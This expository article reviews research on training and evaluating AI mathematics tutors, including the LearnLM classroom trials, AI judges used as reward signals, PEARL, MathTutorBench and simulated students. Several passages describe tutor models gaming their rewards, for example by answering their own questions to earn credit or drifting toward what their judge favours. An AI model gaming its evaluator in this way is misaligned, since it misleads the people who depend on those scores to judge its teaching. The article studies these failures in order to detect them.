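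The readers preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o by 31%, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11% and to Gemini 1.5 Pro by 13%. These figures are average strengths of preference on a seven-point scale, not the share of readers who preferred LearnLM. If 100% means that everyone always chose "much better", a lead of 13% is a modest 0.4 of a point or so, where "slightly better" counts as one point.

The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro is the most useful because Google made LearnLM from that model and gave both the same instructions. LearnLM's lead therefore comes from the added training, not a better prompt. The comparison doesn't show how much of the lead came from reinforcement learning, because Google also changed the example conversations.

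On average, the people who played the students liked Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude about as much as LearnLM. Those who preferred LearnLM more often mentioned that it challenged them and didn't just give them the answers, while those who preferred another model more often mentioned clarity, the amount of information or the style of conversation. One found LearnLM "a bit patronizing", and another thought it held back answers when the student clearly needed them.

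Google found a similar split in a small study of medical teaching. Nine physician educators consistently preferred LearnLM to Gemini 1.5 Pro, while 18 medical students leaned towards it without a decisive preference. The physics experiment by Deslauriers and colleagues suggests that learners may undervalue teaching that makes them work, so the students' weaker preference doesn't prove the physicians wrong. But the physicians didn't measure learning either. They rated LearnLM against a rubric based on the principles that had guided Google's work from the start, and Google acknowledges that it is unclear how well such ratings translate into better learning outcomes.

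### From LearnLM into Gemini

By December 2024 Google had added some of the teaching data to Gemini 2.0. In *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (2025), it again asked educators to compare models, this time Gemini 2.5 Pro and its rivals. One language teacher complained that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "simply gave the answers". Later that year, Google advised developers who wanted LearnLM's abilities to use Gemini 2.5 Pro instead.

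The Gemini app also has a mode called Guided Learning, which is meant to build understanding before giving answers. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, writes that it grew out of the LearnLM work. The merger of LearnLM into Gemini means that users no longer need a special model, but it also makes the effect of the teaching data harder for researchers to measure. They would need a version of Gemini trained without those data, which only Google could make.

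### The first trial with Eedi

Eedi is a British mathematics platform that many secondary schools use in lessons. Each of its multiple-choice questions has one right answer and three wrong ones that each correspond to a known misconception. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google and Eedi, describes a seven-week trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five schools.

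The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive a short, pre-written hint whenever they got the first question of a topic wrong. The other 74 chatted with a tutor instead. For each chat, the platform chose at random between a human tutor working alone and LearnLM under a human tutor's supervision. All 17 tutors were qualified teachers. In the supervised chats, LearnLM drafted every message, and the tutor approved, edited or replaced it before the student saw it. The students knew that their tutors might use AI, but the screen looked the same in both kinds of chat.

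| Outcome, adjusted for earlier performance | Hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on a second try at the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Right on at least one later question on the topic | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Right on the first question of the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The first two rows measure success soon after help, partly on the question the student had just discussed. The last row comes closer to measuring learning, because the student had to answer a question on a new topic that built on the previous one. Students who had needed no help with the previous topic got this question right 69.0% of the time.

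The tutors working with the students approved 76.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged or after changing one or two characters, often to remove an emoji. When they made larger changes, it was often because LearnLM kept asking questions for too long. Of all edits, 44.3% changed the pacing, typically to let a student move on after finding the answer. One tutor described students who knew what they were doing and just wanted to leave.

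The researchers counted five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts. In one, LearnLM gave the wrong highest common factor for 6 and 9, and in another it inserted a Chinese word. Five is a minimum, because the researchers found these errors in a later review of the drafts that tutors had changed, which would have missed any false statement a tutor approved. LearnLM also had unusually good information, since its prompt contained the question, the student's answer, and explanations of the correct answer and the likely misconception. We therefore can't infer much from the low error count about how accurate LearnLM would be on an unfamiliar problem with no answer to consult.

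### The advantage of 5.5 points

The last row of the table attracted the most interest. Students did 5.5 percentage points better after supervised LearnLM than after a human tutor alone. The 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight disadvantage to a large advantage. The researchers put the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6%, which is encouraging but not conclusive.

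The estimate is based on only 328 cases after LearnLM and 376 after a human tutor, all from the same 74 students. Before adjustment, the success rates were 66.8% and 61.7%. Another 19 correct answers in the human-tutor group would have made the rates equal.

The analysis also included only students who started the next topic on the same day, which happened after about 70% of the LearnLM chats and 75% of the human ones. In a later simulation, with tutors playing the students, supervised chats took longer on average (5.1 minutes against 3.9). If slower students more often ran out of time after a LearnLM chat, the students left in the analysis would be somewhat stronger, and LearnLM would look better than it was. This may not have happened, but the random assignment doesn't rule it out.

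The comparison with hints has a different weakness, because students could cancel a chat before it began and the researchers counted those cases as hints. Students who cancel may be less motivated than those who stay, which could make hints look worse. I expect the very large gap on the repeated question would remain if this were corrected, but I am less sure about the smaller ones.

Even if the whole 5.5 points is real, it isn't clear what produced it. The tutoring combined a tuned model, a detailed prompt, Eedi's information about misconceptions and a qualified teacher who could rewrite anything. The trial had no group using an ordinary Gemini model with the same prompt, so it can't isolate the effect of LearnLM's training. Nor did it have a group using LearnLM unsupervised, so it can't separate the model's contribution from the teacher's. A teacher who improves a good draft may well do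 better than either the teacher or the model alone.

LearnLM may also have influenced how the tutors taught. Three of the five tutors the researchers interviewed said they had picked up new teaching ideas from its drafts. If they used those ideas in their own chats, the measured difference would be too small.

### Guided Learning in Sierra Leone

A larger trial tested Guided Learning in ordinary classes, without a tutor checking each message. In *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), Google and the organisation Fab AI report on 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools. Within each school and grade, they randomly assigned about half the classes to use Guided Learning in two of their four weekly mathematics periods for eight weeks. The others continued standard lessons without Gemini.

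Teachers in both groups attended the same training day. In the Gemini lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked with Gemini on a shared device, and the class then discussed what it had learned. An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini.

Students in the Gemini classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, with a 95% interval from 0.027 to 0.488. A gain of that size would move a student from the middle of the group to roughly the 60th percentile. The estimate uses the 1,423 students who took both tests and adjusts for their starting scores. The adjustment is reasonable because the Gemini classes started slightly behind, but without it the estimate is 0.216 and not statistically significant. The interval is wide because the researchers randomised 48 classes rather than 1,763 individual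 students.

Ghahramani describes the gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in eight weeks. That conversion uses average progress in low- and middle-income countries, and it implies that students there gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations in a typical year. The same gain would equal fewer years of progress where students normally learn more, so standard deviations are the better measure of the effect.

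The effect also varied widely among students. Those who started with stronger mathematics gained more, with the benefit growing by 0.195 for each extra standard deviation in the starting score. In grade 8 the estimated effect was about +0.35, but in grade 7 it was slightly negative, at −0.078. Only 16 of the classes were in grade 7, so I wouldn't conclude that Guided Learning harms younger students. But the positive average came entirely from grade 8, which matters to a school considering Guided Learning for grade 7.

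Gemini seems to have behaved as its designers intended in the conversations. Another Gemini model classified its messages and found guiding questions in 76.4% of them and direct solutions in 2.1%. The share of student activity aimed only at getting solutions fell from 25% in the first week to 6% in the last. This is good evidence that Gemini rarely gave answers away, although the researchers couldn't link conversations to individual test scores because students shared devices.

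As with Eedi, the trial tested a combination. Students in the Gemini classes also got devices, pair work and specially prepared lessons. A comparison group with the same devices and lesson structure but an ordinary chatbot would have shown whether the teaching data mattered. Google also replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks of the trial. A school can still use the results to decide whether to adopt the whole package, but a developer can't tell from them whether rewarding expert teaching preferences helped. That question is especially important because other AI tutors have failed to raise results.

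### The second trial with Eedi

Eedi and Google DeepMind designed a second trial that should give a clearer picture of learning over time. Eedi's *Launched* describes 1,525 students in 10 British secondary schools. Each student stays in one of four groups throughout the trial:

- standard Eedi practice material and videos;
- an AI tutor that knows the question and the likely misconception;
- an AI tutor that also has information about the student;
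- a human tutor working alone.

Human tutors check every AI message in this trial too. The main outcome is now STAR Maths, a standardised test that students take before and after the trial, instead of the next question on the platform. According to the trial's public registration, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), the extra information includes the student's past results, earlier misconceptions and place in the curriculum.

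The researchers prioritized comparing the two AI groups. With the originally planned 1,200 students, they calculated a 99% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between those groups, but only a 59% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1. A null result would therefore not rule out a small benefit from giving the AI information about the student.

Eedi planned to share results in summer 2026. The trial can't measure what LearnLM's training adds, because no group uses an untuned model, and it can't show how the AI tutor performs without a teacher checking its messages. Google continues to test Guided Learning in ordinary classes. Fab AI's *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (2026) registers one such test, which measures science scores in Indian junior schools.

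## Rewarding a good mark from an AI judge

An AI judge can mark every dialogue in a training run, which no group of teachers could do. Its marks are a useful reward only if they reflect what a good teacher would notice, including whether the tutor has correctly diagnosed the student's mistake.

### Marking feedback on wrong answers

Scarlatos, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Validity of Automatically Generated Feedback via Reinforcement Learning*, worked with 1,418 multiple-choice questions from Eedi, the platform that later hosted the LearnLM trials. Mathematics teachers had written a short message for each wrong answer. The researchers trained a small model, Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, to write such messages itself, and GPT-4 marked messages by answering five yes-or-no questions:

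- Is the message correct and relevant to the student's answer (C)?
- Does it avoid revealing the right answer (R)?
- Does it make a useful suggestion (S)?
- Does it identify the student's error (D)?
- Is its tone encouraging (P)?

Each yes counts as 1 and each no as 0:

score = C × (C + R + S + D + P) / 5

An incorrect message scores zero, however kind it is. One question asks what fraction of a week a person works if she works 36 hours, and a student answers 18/84 instead of 3/14. The message "It looks like you have simplified, but not fully" scored 0.6 because GPT-4 found no suggestion or encouragement in it.

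For most wrong answers, the researchers had four messages, one from a teacher and three from older OpenAI models. Any two that GPT-4 scored differently made a preference pair for DPO. The researchers also made pairs of teacher messages without using GPT-4's scores. The preferred message was written for the student's actual answer, and the rejected one for another wrong answer, usually to the same question. Both messages are well written, so the main difference is whether they fit the student's mistake.

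GPT-4 then marked messages for questions that the model had not seen in training (all figures are percentages):

| Source of the messages | Correct | Answer not revealed | Suggestion | Error identified | Encouraging | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, instructions only | 63 | 63 | 74 | 43 | 100 | 49 |
| Llama 2, imitating teachers | 65 | 98 | 49 | 68 | 19 | 49 |
| DPO on GPT-4's marks | 70 | 93 | 95 | 82 | 66 | 65 |
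| DPO on marks and mismatched messages | 77 | 96 | 95 | 86 | 57 | 71 |
| Teachers | 91 | 98 | 67 | 82 | 41 | 73 |

Correctness was 12 points higher than with imitation alone, and 7 of those points came from adding the mismatched pairs. The final model nearly matched the teachers' overall score, although 23% of its messages failed on correctness, compared with 9% of the teachers'. It made up for this by including suggestions and encouragement, which the teachers often left out because they wrote their messages without knowing the marking scheme.

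GPT-4's marks were used both for training and for these results, so the researchers compared them with the marks two people gave on 80 messages. GPT-4 agreed with the people on 76% of judgements, and the correlation between their overall scores was 0.56, where 1 would be perfect. When GPT-4 marked a message as correct, the people agreed about 80% of the time.

GPT-4 tended to accept wrong messages that sounded convincing. In one question, a shop takes 20% off a jacket and a loyalty card takes a further 10% off the reduced price, which makes 28% in total. A student answered 8%, and the message said the student had added the two discounts. Adding them gives 30%, so the student must have done something else, but GPT-4 marked the message as correct. A model trained on such marks can earn a good score by guessing confidently at the error. GPT-4 also gave its own messages an overall score of 94%.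 Scarlatos and colleagues suspect this is too high, partly because GPT-4 avoided mistakes by staying vague about what the student had done wrong.

### PEARL: eight marks for a whole dialogue

In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to mark complete tutoring dialogues. They started with Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight chatbot, and fine-tuned it on 193,000 examples of tutoring by another model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The tutor then practised with a simulated student. The judge was a third model, trained to mark on 803,000 examples labelled by Gemini 3 Pro. It was given the reference solution, so it didn't have to solve the problem itself, and information about what the simulated student understood.

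The judge marks the tutor on accuracy, answer leakage (whether the tutor avoids giving away the answer), completeness, cognitive load (whether the student gets a manageable amount of information), guiding questions, metacognition (whether the tutor gets the student to reflect on their reasoning), adaptation to the student, and emotional support. The training program turns these marks into a reward in several steps.

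It first checks whether the tutor completed the lesson. If not, every mark becomes zero. Without this check, a tutor could earn marks for asking patient questions that never led the student to a solution.

The program then averages the scores within each dimension and rounds the result to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. Rounding matters because PEARL, like GRPO, divides differences in reward by the spread within a group of dialogues. Without rounding, a group of two dialogues that scored 0.71 and 0.74 for emotional support would get advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if they had scored 0 and 1. With rounding, both score 0.7.

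Finally, the program calculates a separate advantage for each dimension and averages the eight. This stops the dimension with the largest spread from dominating the update, but it can also give small differences too much weight. Suppose there are only two dialogues. The first scores 0.9 for leakage control and 0.7 for emotional support, and the second scores 0.1 and 0.9. The first has the higher total, 1.6 to 1.0. With separate advantages, the first gets +1 and −1 and the second gets −1 and +1, so both average zero, and the second dialogue's slightly warmer tone makes up for giving away the answer. PEARL uses groups of eight, so the advantages will rarely cancel exactly, but the same thing can happen to a lesser degree.

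Chang and colleagues also had to discourage long dialogues. In a version without a length penalty, reinforcement learning increased the average length from 6.8 rounds to 16.7, and the judge's marks went up. The final version subtracts a tiny amount from a dialogue's mark for every turn beyond the length of the shortest completed dialogue in the group. Adding this penalty cut the average from 15.0 rounds to 6.9. When the judge gives dialogues the same mark, the penalty alone determines which one the update favours.

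### Large gains in style, a small gain in accuracy

Chang and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro as a separate judge to test the finished tutor. The last column of this table shows each gain divided by the largest gain possible, because a mark that starts high, such as 85.7, has less room to rise.

| Mark out of 100 | Base model | After training | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.7 | 88.6 | 20% |
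| Leakage control | 41.1 | 76.5 | 60% |
| Completeness | 92.2 | 94.7 | 32% |
| Cognitive load | 72.3 | 86.9 | 53% |
| Guiding questions | 73.1 | 77.3 | 16% |
| Metacognition | 37.0 | 82.6 | 72% |
| Adaptation | 60.9 | 73.5 | 32% |
| Emotional support | 90.7 | 93.3 | 28% |
| Average | 69.1 | 84.2 | 49% |

Accuracy's high starting point explains only part of its small gain. Training removed about a fifth of the shortfall in accuracy, compared with three-fifths for leakage control and nearly three-quarters for metacognition. Not every aspect of teaching style was easy to improve, though. Training removed an even smaller share of the shortfall in guiding questions than in accuracy.

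The metacognition score may have risen so much because a tutor can improve it with a few habits. The judge looks for requests to explain or check an answer and for a summary of the method at the end, and a tutor can add these to almost any dialogue. No similar habit prevents false statements about the student's work.

According to PEARL's own judge, accuracy fell from 87.9 to 83.5 when the model imitated DeepSeek's dialogues, then rose to 94.0 during reinforcement learning. The reward therefore improved correctness, though part of the improvement was recovery of the accuracy lost in the earlier stage. The net gain was 6.1 points when scored by PEARL's judge and 2.9 when scored by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

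### A second judge and human teachers

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to detect overoptimisation against an AI judge. At regular intervals during training, the researchers mark the same replies with the training judge and with a stronger judge from a different model family. If the training judge is merely lenient, its marks stay above the stronger judge's by a constant amount. If its marks rise while the stronger judge's fall, the model is exploiting the training judge.

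PEARL's results allow a rough version of this check. The average gain was 13.3 points under its own judge and 15.1 under Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the two judges broadly agreed. But PEARL's judge scored the finished tutor slightly above GPT-5.1 (92.9 against 91.8), while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored it slightly below (84.2 against 85.7). This small difference is what one would expect if the tutor had adapted a little to its own judge. The two judges are also not fully independent, because PEARL's judge was trained on marks from Gemini 3 Pro, a closely related model to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

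A better check comes from experienced teachers, who compared pairs of complete dialogues without knowing which tutor had produced which. With a tie counted as half a win, PEARL won 66% of comparisons with its base model, 80% and 83% with two open tutoring models, 43% with GPT-5.1 and 41% with Gemini 3 Flash. The teachers' preferences put these five rival models in the same order as Gemini 3.1 Pro's average marks, which is good evidence that the training improved the dialogues and not just the judge's opinion of them.

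The teachers could not judge whether anyone had learned, because the student in every dialogue was a language model. This limitation is common in the field. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a review of 88 studies, found that 76 had evidence of teaching quality or something stronger, but only 10 directly measured learning in people.

### MathTutorBench and its pedagogy score

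*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) is a set of tests for models that tutor mathematics. Some tests check whether a model can solve problems or find a student's mistake. In others, the model writes the next tutor reply in a conversation, and a small reward model scores that reply for pedagogy. The result is a win rate, the share of cases in which the tutoring model's reply scores higher than a human teacher's.

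The scorer has 1.5 billion weights and learned from about 8,100 pairs of replies. Just over half of the pairs came from *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024), in which four people labelled tutor replies for eight qualities, such as locating the mistake and giving guidance. The labellers had postgraduate degrees in computer science but did not need teaching experience. In each of these pairs, Macina and colleagues preferred the reply with more of the desired qualities. In the other pairs, they preferred a teacher's probing question to a piece of the worked solution.

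Macina and colleagues tested the scorer on 482 replies by novice tutors, each paired with an expert teacher's rewrite. The scorer rated the expert's version higher 84% of the time. General AI judges did so less than 70% of the time, even with detailed instructions, and reward models for ordinary chatbots did little better than guessing.

In one of their examples, the scorer gave a low score to a reply that confirmed a wrong answer, but a high score to a question about the wrong step. A student has to work out the cost of mini croissants, at $8 for 12, to make two sandwiches each for 24 people. The student correctly calculates that this makes 48 sandwiches but then assumes that each needs two croissants, and gets $64 instead of $32. The scorer gave −4.25 to a reply that confirmed the $64, and 7.66 to one that asked how many croissants each sandwich needs. But it also gave 7.47 to a reply that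 questioned the correct step, asking why the student had multiplied 24 by 2.

The pedagogy score is also a poor guide to whether the tutor can do the mathematics. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights had the same win rate as Google's LearnLM 1.5 Pro, 64%. But when a conversation contained a student's wrong answer, the Llama model reached the correct answer only 13% of the time, compared with 74% for LearnLM. The benchmark reports these abilities separately, but a developer who used the pedagogy score alone as a reward would miss the difference. Macina and colleagues warn that models could learn to exploit that score.

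Training for better teaching can make a model worse at mathematics. When other researchers turned a mathematics model into a tutor, SocraticLM, its win rate rose from 6% to 39%, but its accuracy on word problems fell from 88% to 73%. LearnLM did well at both teaching and mathematics, so the loss isn't inevitable. Both win rates come from single replies in conversations of at most ten turns, so they are weak evidence of how a tutor would handle a whole lesson.

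### How well AI judges agree with teachers

In 2024, Maurya and colleagues tried two small models as judges, and most of the correlations with human labels were negative. Larger judges with better instructions have agreed with people much more closely. The judge in *ELBench* (2026), a set of tests for educational models, had an agreement of 0.83 with human markers on a scale that corrects for chance, close to the 0.856 between human markers. That judge was the best of several candidates, so a developer who picks a judge without comparing several may get a worse one.

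AI judges agree more closely with experts when they have detailed criteria. In *MMTutorBench* (2025), an AI judge's marks correlated with experts' marks at 0.725 when it used a marking scheme written for the task, and at 0.563 without one. The marks of two AI judges using the same scheme correlated with each other at above 0.98, so adding a second judge may do little to correct the first one's errors.

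How closely an AI judge agrees with human experts also depends on which quality it marks. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), the judge's marks had a correlation with those of experienced mathematics tutors of 0.787 for how caring a reply was, but only 0.541 for how useful it was. Usefulness is harder than tone to judge from the wording of a reply because it depends on what the student has misunderstood.

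Chang and colleagues compared several judges on 300 pairs of complete dialogues that two experienced teachers had assessed. PEARL's judge chose the same dialogue as the teachers 82% of the time, GPT-5.1 did so 78% of the time, and the model from which PEARL's judge was built did so only 55% of the time. MathTutorBench's scorer matched the teachers 51% of the time, no better than chance. It had been trained to compare single replies rather than complete dialogues, but the result shows that a good score on one task can transfer badly to another.

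Agreement for PEARL's judge ranged from 94% on pairs that Gemini 3.1 Pro had marked far apart to 69% on pairs it had marked close together. The lower figure may matter more for training, because the program compares dialogues by the same tutor about the same problem, many of which will be similar.

The reward model that did worst in that comparison, at 46%, had already been used to train a tutor. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) built it in *Cultivating Helpful, Personalized, and Creative AI Tutors* to score single answers for helpfulness, personalisation and creativity. They trained one version on human labels and another on AI labels. For helpfulness, the AI-label version predicted new AI labels correctly 79% of the time, while the human-label version predicted new human labels correctly 62% of the time. Song and colleagues suggest that the human labels were less consistent. That is plausible,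 but consistent labels can still be wrong, and a reward model can accurately learn another model's bias.

An AI judge that agrees closely with human markers on average can still have a loophole. *EduFair-Bench* (2026) reports agreement between 0.79 and 1.00 across five qualities of tutoring, where 1 is perfect. In one conversation, the tutor asked a question and immediately answered it. The AI judge gave credit for guidance because the reply contained a question, but the human marker gave none. A rare error hardly affects the average, but reinforcement learning could make it common by rewarding the tutor each time it answers its own question.

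### When the marking scheme leaves something out

A judge can also apply its criteria correctly and still reward worse teaching if the criteria omit something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that beat its untrained version under a detailed marking scheme but lost when similar judges compared the replies without a scheme. The marking scheme had allowed the model to become less precise, relevant and concise.

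In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) found an example in teaching. Their metric scores a plan of five learning activities. For each activity, the tutor makes five choices, such as how difficult the content should be and how much support to give, and fixed tables score each choice against a description of the learner. The tables don't account for any change in the learner during the plan, so the best-scoring plan repeats the same choices in all five activities.

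The researchers fine-tuned a model on such plans by imitation, not reinforcement learning. It then made the same choices in every plan, including those for 200 new learners. On the 30 cases that educators also rated, the metric rose from +0.05 to +0.42, on a scale from −1 to +1. But the ratings from 31 educators, who didn't know which plans had changed, fell from 4.46 to 3.03 out of 5. Their ratings of eight unchanged plans stayed about the same.

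Repetition was probably not the only cause, because the new plans also came with generic explanations that hardly mentioned the learner, and the researchers couldn't fully separate the two effects. But educators often complained about monotony, and they gave especially low ratings when they did. The overall score also rose despite a clear failure to adapt. All 200 new learners got repeated practice as their type of task, whatever they already knew, and the score for that choice fell from 0.24 to 0.04. A judge that reads the whole dialogue and marks adaptation, as PEARL's does, might at least detect such repetition.

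## Rewarding a simulated student's next answer

A tutor's reply is supposed to change what the student does next, but an AI judge scores the reply itself. Some researchers therefore base the reward on the student's next answer, using a model that either predicts the answer or plays the student. The quality of the reward depends on how closely the model resembles a real student. The method also assumes that the tutor should aim for a correct answer in the next turn.

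### Choosing between tutor replies

In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) trained a tutor model on predictions of the student's next reply. They used MathDial, a collection of conversations in which crowd workers tutor students simulated by GPT-3.5 on school word problems the students got wrong. For each tutor turn, the researchers collected four possible replies, one each from the human tutor, GPT-4o and two small Llama models. They gave GPT-4o detailed instructions about good teaching but asked the Llama models only in general terms to act as a mathematics tutor, so the Llama models supplied most of the weaker replies.

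Each tutor reply got two scores. The first, y, was the probability that the student's next answer would be right, according to a model called LLMKT, which estimates how well the student knows each skill the tutor's question requires and combines the estimates. If one tutor turn led to a right answer and another to a wrong one, LLMKT gave the first the higher probability about 76% of the time. That figure comes from MathDial, where GPT-3.5 plays the student, so it measures how well LLMKT predicts GPT-3.5's answers, not children's.

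The second score, r, was GPT-4o's overall mark from 1 to 10, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Its marking scheme covered accuracy, progress, finding the error, hinting, withholding the final answer and encouragement. The researchers then combined the two:

score = λ × y + (1 − λ) × r

They normally set λ to 0.5 and counted one reply as preferred over another if its score was more than 0.1 higher. This produced 9,662 preference pairs. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate GPT-4o's replies, then trained it on the pairs with DPO.

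In one test conversation, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 for half a dozen, and the student has mistaken her $60 of income per dozen for profit. The human tutor reminded the student that the strawberries cost money and said to try again. LLMKT estimated a 33% chance that the student's next answer would be right. GPT-4o's reply worked out the $5 profit on half a dozen and asked for the total, and the estimate was 59%. The trained tutor asked for $50 divided by 2, and the estimate was 84%. GPT-4o gave both AI replies full marks, even though its own did half the problem for the student. The combined scores are therefore about 0.80 for GPT-4o's reply and 0.92 for the trained tutor's, a large enough gap to make a preference pair.

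### Better predictions and smaller questions

| Tutor | Predicted chance of a right answer | GPT-4o's mark out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutors | 45% | 6.97 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 9.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions only | 43% | 7.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitating GPT-4o | 47% | 8.93 |
| The same model after DPO | 65% | 9.37 |

DPO raised by 18 percentage points the predicted chance that the student would answer correctly, and brought a small open model's scores close to GPT-4o's. It improved the accuracy of the tutor's own statements much less. GPT-4o judged 82% of the original Llama model's replies accurate, 95% after imitation and 97% after DPO.

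LLMKT supplied both the reward and the main result, so a human check matters. Two university students ranked replies from the human tutors, GPT-4o and the trained tutor at 50 points in ten conversations, by how likely each was to lead to a correct answer. The trained tutor had the best average rank, 1.75, against 2.12 for the human tutors and 2.13 for GPT-4o, and the differences were statistically significant. But the rank correlation between the two students was only 0.06, barely better than chance, and their average correlation with LLMKT was 0.08. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that the tutor improved and almost no evidence that LLMKT's individual predictions are right.

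Scarlatos and colleagues found that the tutor raised the predictions mainly by asking smaller, more concrete questions. Some still required thought, such as how long a 200 GB download takes at 2 GB a minute. Others needed only simple arithmetic, such as dividing 50 by 2, which a student can do without seeing why the cost of half a dozen matters. The reward is the same whether or not the student sees this. The tutor also sometimes ignored what a student had got right in a partly correct answer.

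### Planning over a whole conversation

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Multi-turn Student Outcomes with LLM Tutors*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, criticises tutors that optimise one turn at a time because the best reply for a single turn may simply give the answer away. GPT-4o's marking scheme prevents the most obvious form of this problem, and 99% of the DPO tutor's replies were marked as withholding the final answer. But a tutor can also score well by leading a student through a whole solution in steps so small that the student never has to choose one.

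The workshop paper addresses this by planning over the whole conversation. It reports 50% better long-term outcomes than prompting, with simulated students working on GSM8K word problems. *Efficient RL for optimizing conversation level outcomes with an LLM-based tutor* (Nam, Gottesman and colleagues, 2025) describes what appears to be an earlier version of the method in more detail.

In their tutor, a small policy chooses the kind of reply and Claude 3 Sonnet writes it. After each student message, language models answer a set of questions about the conversation, such as whether the student is asking something or sounds positive. The answers form a list of 25 numbers, the state s, which the policy uses to choose one of four actions: instruct, encourage, bring the student's attention back, or ask a question.

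A conversation earns +1 if the simulated student solves the problem within 20 turns and −1 if not, and the turns in between earn nothing. The method has to work out which earlier actions deserve the credit. It does this by estimating Q(s, a), the future reward to expect after taking action a in state s:

Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ × (highest Q available in the next state)

Here r is the immediate reward, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later success worth less. Suppose encouraging the student would lead to a state worth 0.5, and asking a question would lead to a state worth 0.8. With γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, the two actions are worth 0.45 and 0.72. The policy therefore chooses the question, even if the student's next answer is likely to be wrong.

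Nam and colleagues trained the policy on 5,500 conversations about one average-speed problem, with Claude writing both sides. In 300 further conversations about the same problem, the simulated student succeeded more often with the policy than with a tutor that was only prompted. On seven new problems, the policy's advantage was not statistically significant. The workshop paper's gain on GSM8K suggests that a later version transferred better, but both results come from simulated students.

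Planning ahead doesn't prevent answer leakage on its own. A simulated student who copies the answer earns the tutor the same +1 as one who works it out, and γ makes the quicker success worth more. The comparison with prompting was also flawed, because the prompted tutor was instructed not to give the solution and the policy was not. This difference can't explain the whole gain, since a policy that merely imitated the original conversations also lacked this instruction and did worse than the prompted tutor. But the success rate alone can't show how much of the improvement came from better guidance.

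Adak and colleagues describe a trade-off between frequent and delayed rewards. Frequent rewards are easier to learn from but also easier to game. Delayed rewards reflect student learning more closely, but they are noisier and depend more on the simulator. A tutor that plans over 20 turns needs a simulated student who behaves realistically for all 20.

### How prompted students differ from real ones

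The easiest way to simulate a student is to tell a capable chatbot to act like one. Nam and colleagues asked Claude to play a sixth-grader who struggles with mathematics, makes a particular mistake and is easily distracted. Several researchers have since questioned how well such instructions work.

*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and reports that Yuan and colleagues (2026) call the central difficulty the "competence paradox". A model that knows the subject has to behave like someone who knows only part of it, but its reasoning and helpfulness tend to override the description of the student. Scarlatos, Lee, Woodhead and Lan (2026) compared simulated students with real ones and found systematic differences in how often they solved problems and the kinds of errors they made. Teachers interviewed by Martynova and colleagues (2025) found simulated students too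 attentive, emotionally flat, too sophisticated in their language and inconsistent from one turn to the next.

*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), citing other research from the same year, adds that students simulated by prompting a chatbot make "performative errors" and "learn unnaturally well". If a chatbot makes a mistake because its instructions require one, it may drop the mistake at the first hint, even a poor one.

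If the simulated student recovers after every hint, good and bad hints get the same reward, so GRPO can't favour the good ones. If the student recovers slightly more often after long explanations, for reasons unrelated to how people learn, the tutor will learn to write long explanations.

One alternative is to use a weaker model that makes its own mistakes, as Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues did with their fixed student model. Yang and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and the University of Illinois, instead trained a simulator on real students' records.

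### StudentSim's two measures and two training stages

Yang and colleagues score a simulator on behavioural fidelity and responsiveness to guidance. Behavioural fidelity measures how closely its answers match a particular student's, including the mistakes. Responsiveness measures how often it gives the correct answer after reading the student's wrong answer and a tutor's comments on it. In chess, fidelity is the share of positions in which the simulator picks the move the player made. Responsiveness is the share in which, after guidance, it picks the move that Stockfish, a very strong chess program, rates best.

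Few students leave enough records to train a model from scratch, so training has two stages. In the first, a small language model with 4 billion weights learns from the records of many students. For chess, it learned from 100,000 records from 100 players on the website Lichess. A fifth of the training examples included guidance and a corrected move. The second stage continues the training on 1,000 records from one player to produce a simulator of that player.

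The first stage teaches common mistakes and how to use guidance, and the second adds one player's habits. To test whether the variety of players mattered, the researchers replaced the pooled records with 100 copies of one player's records. In a test on three players, fidelity fell from 51% to 46% and responsiveness from 90% to 83%.

These are the main chess results, averaged over 30 players:

| Simulator | Behavioural fidelity | Responsiveness to guidance |
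|---|---|---|
| Maia2 | 45% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4, prompted to play the student | 23% | 72% |
| StudentSim | 51% | 91% |

Maia2 predicts human players' moves from the position and the player's rating. It can't read guidance, so its 27% only shows how often it would have picked the best move without any. GPT-5.4 can read guidance but predicts an individual's moves poorly.

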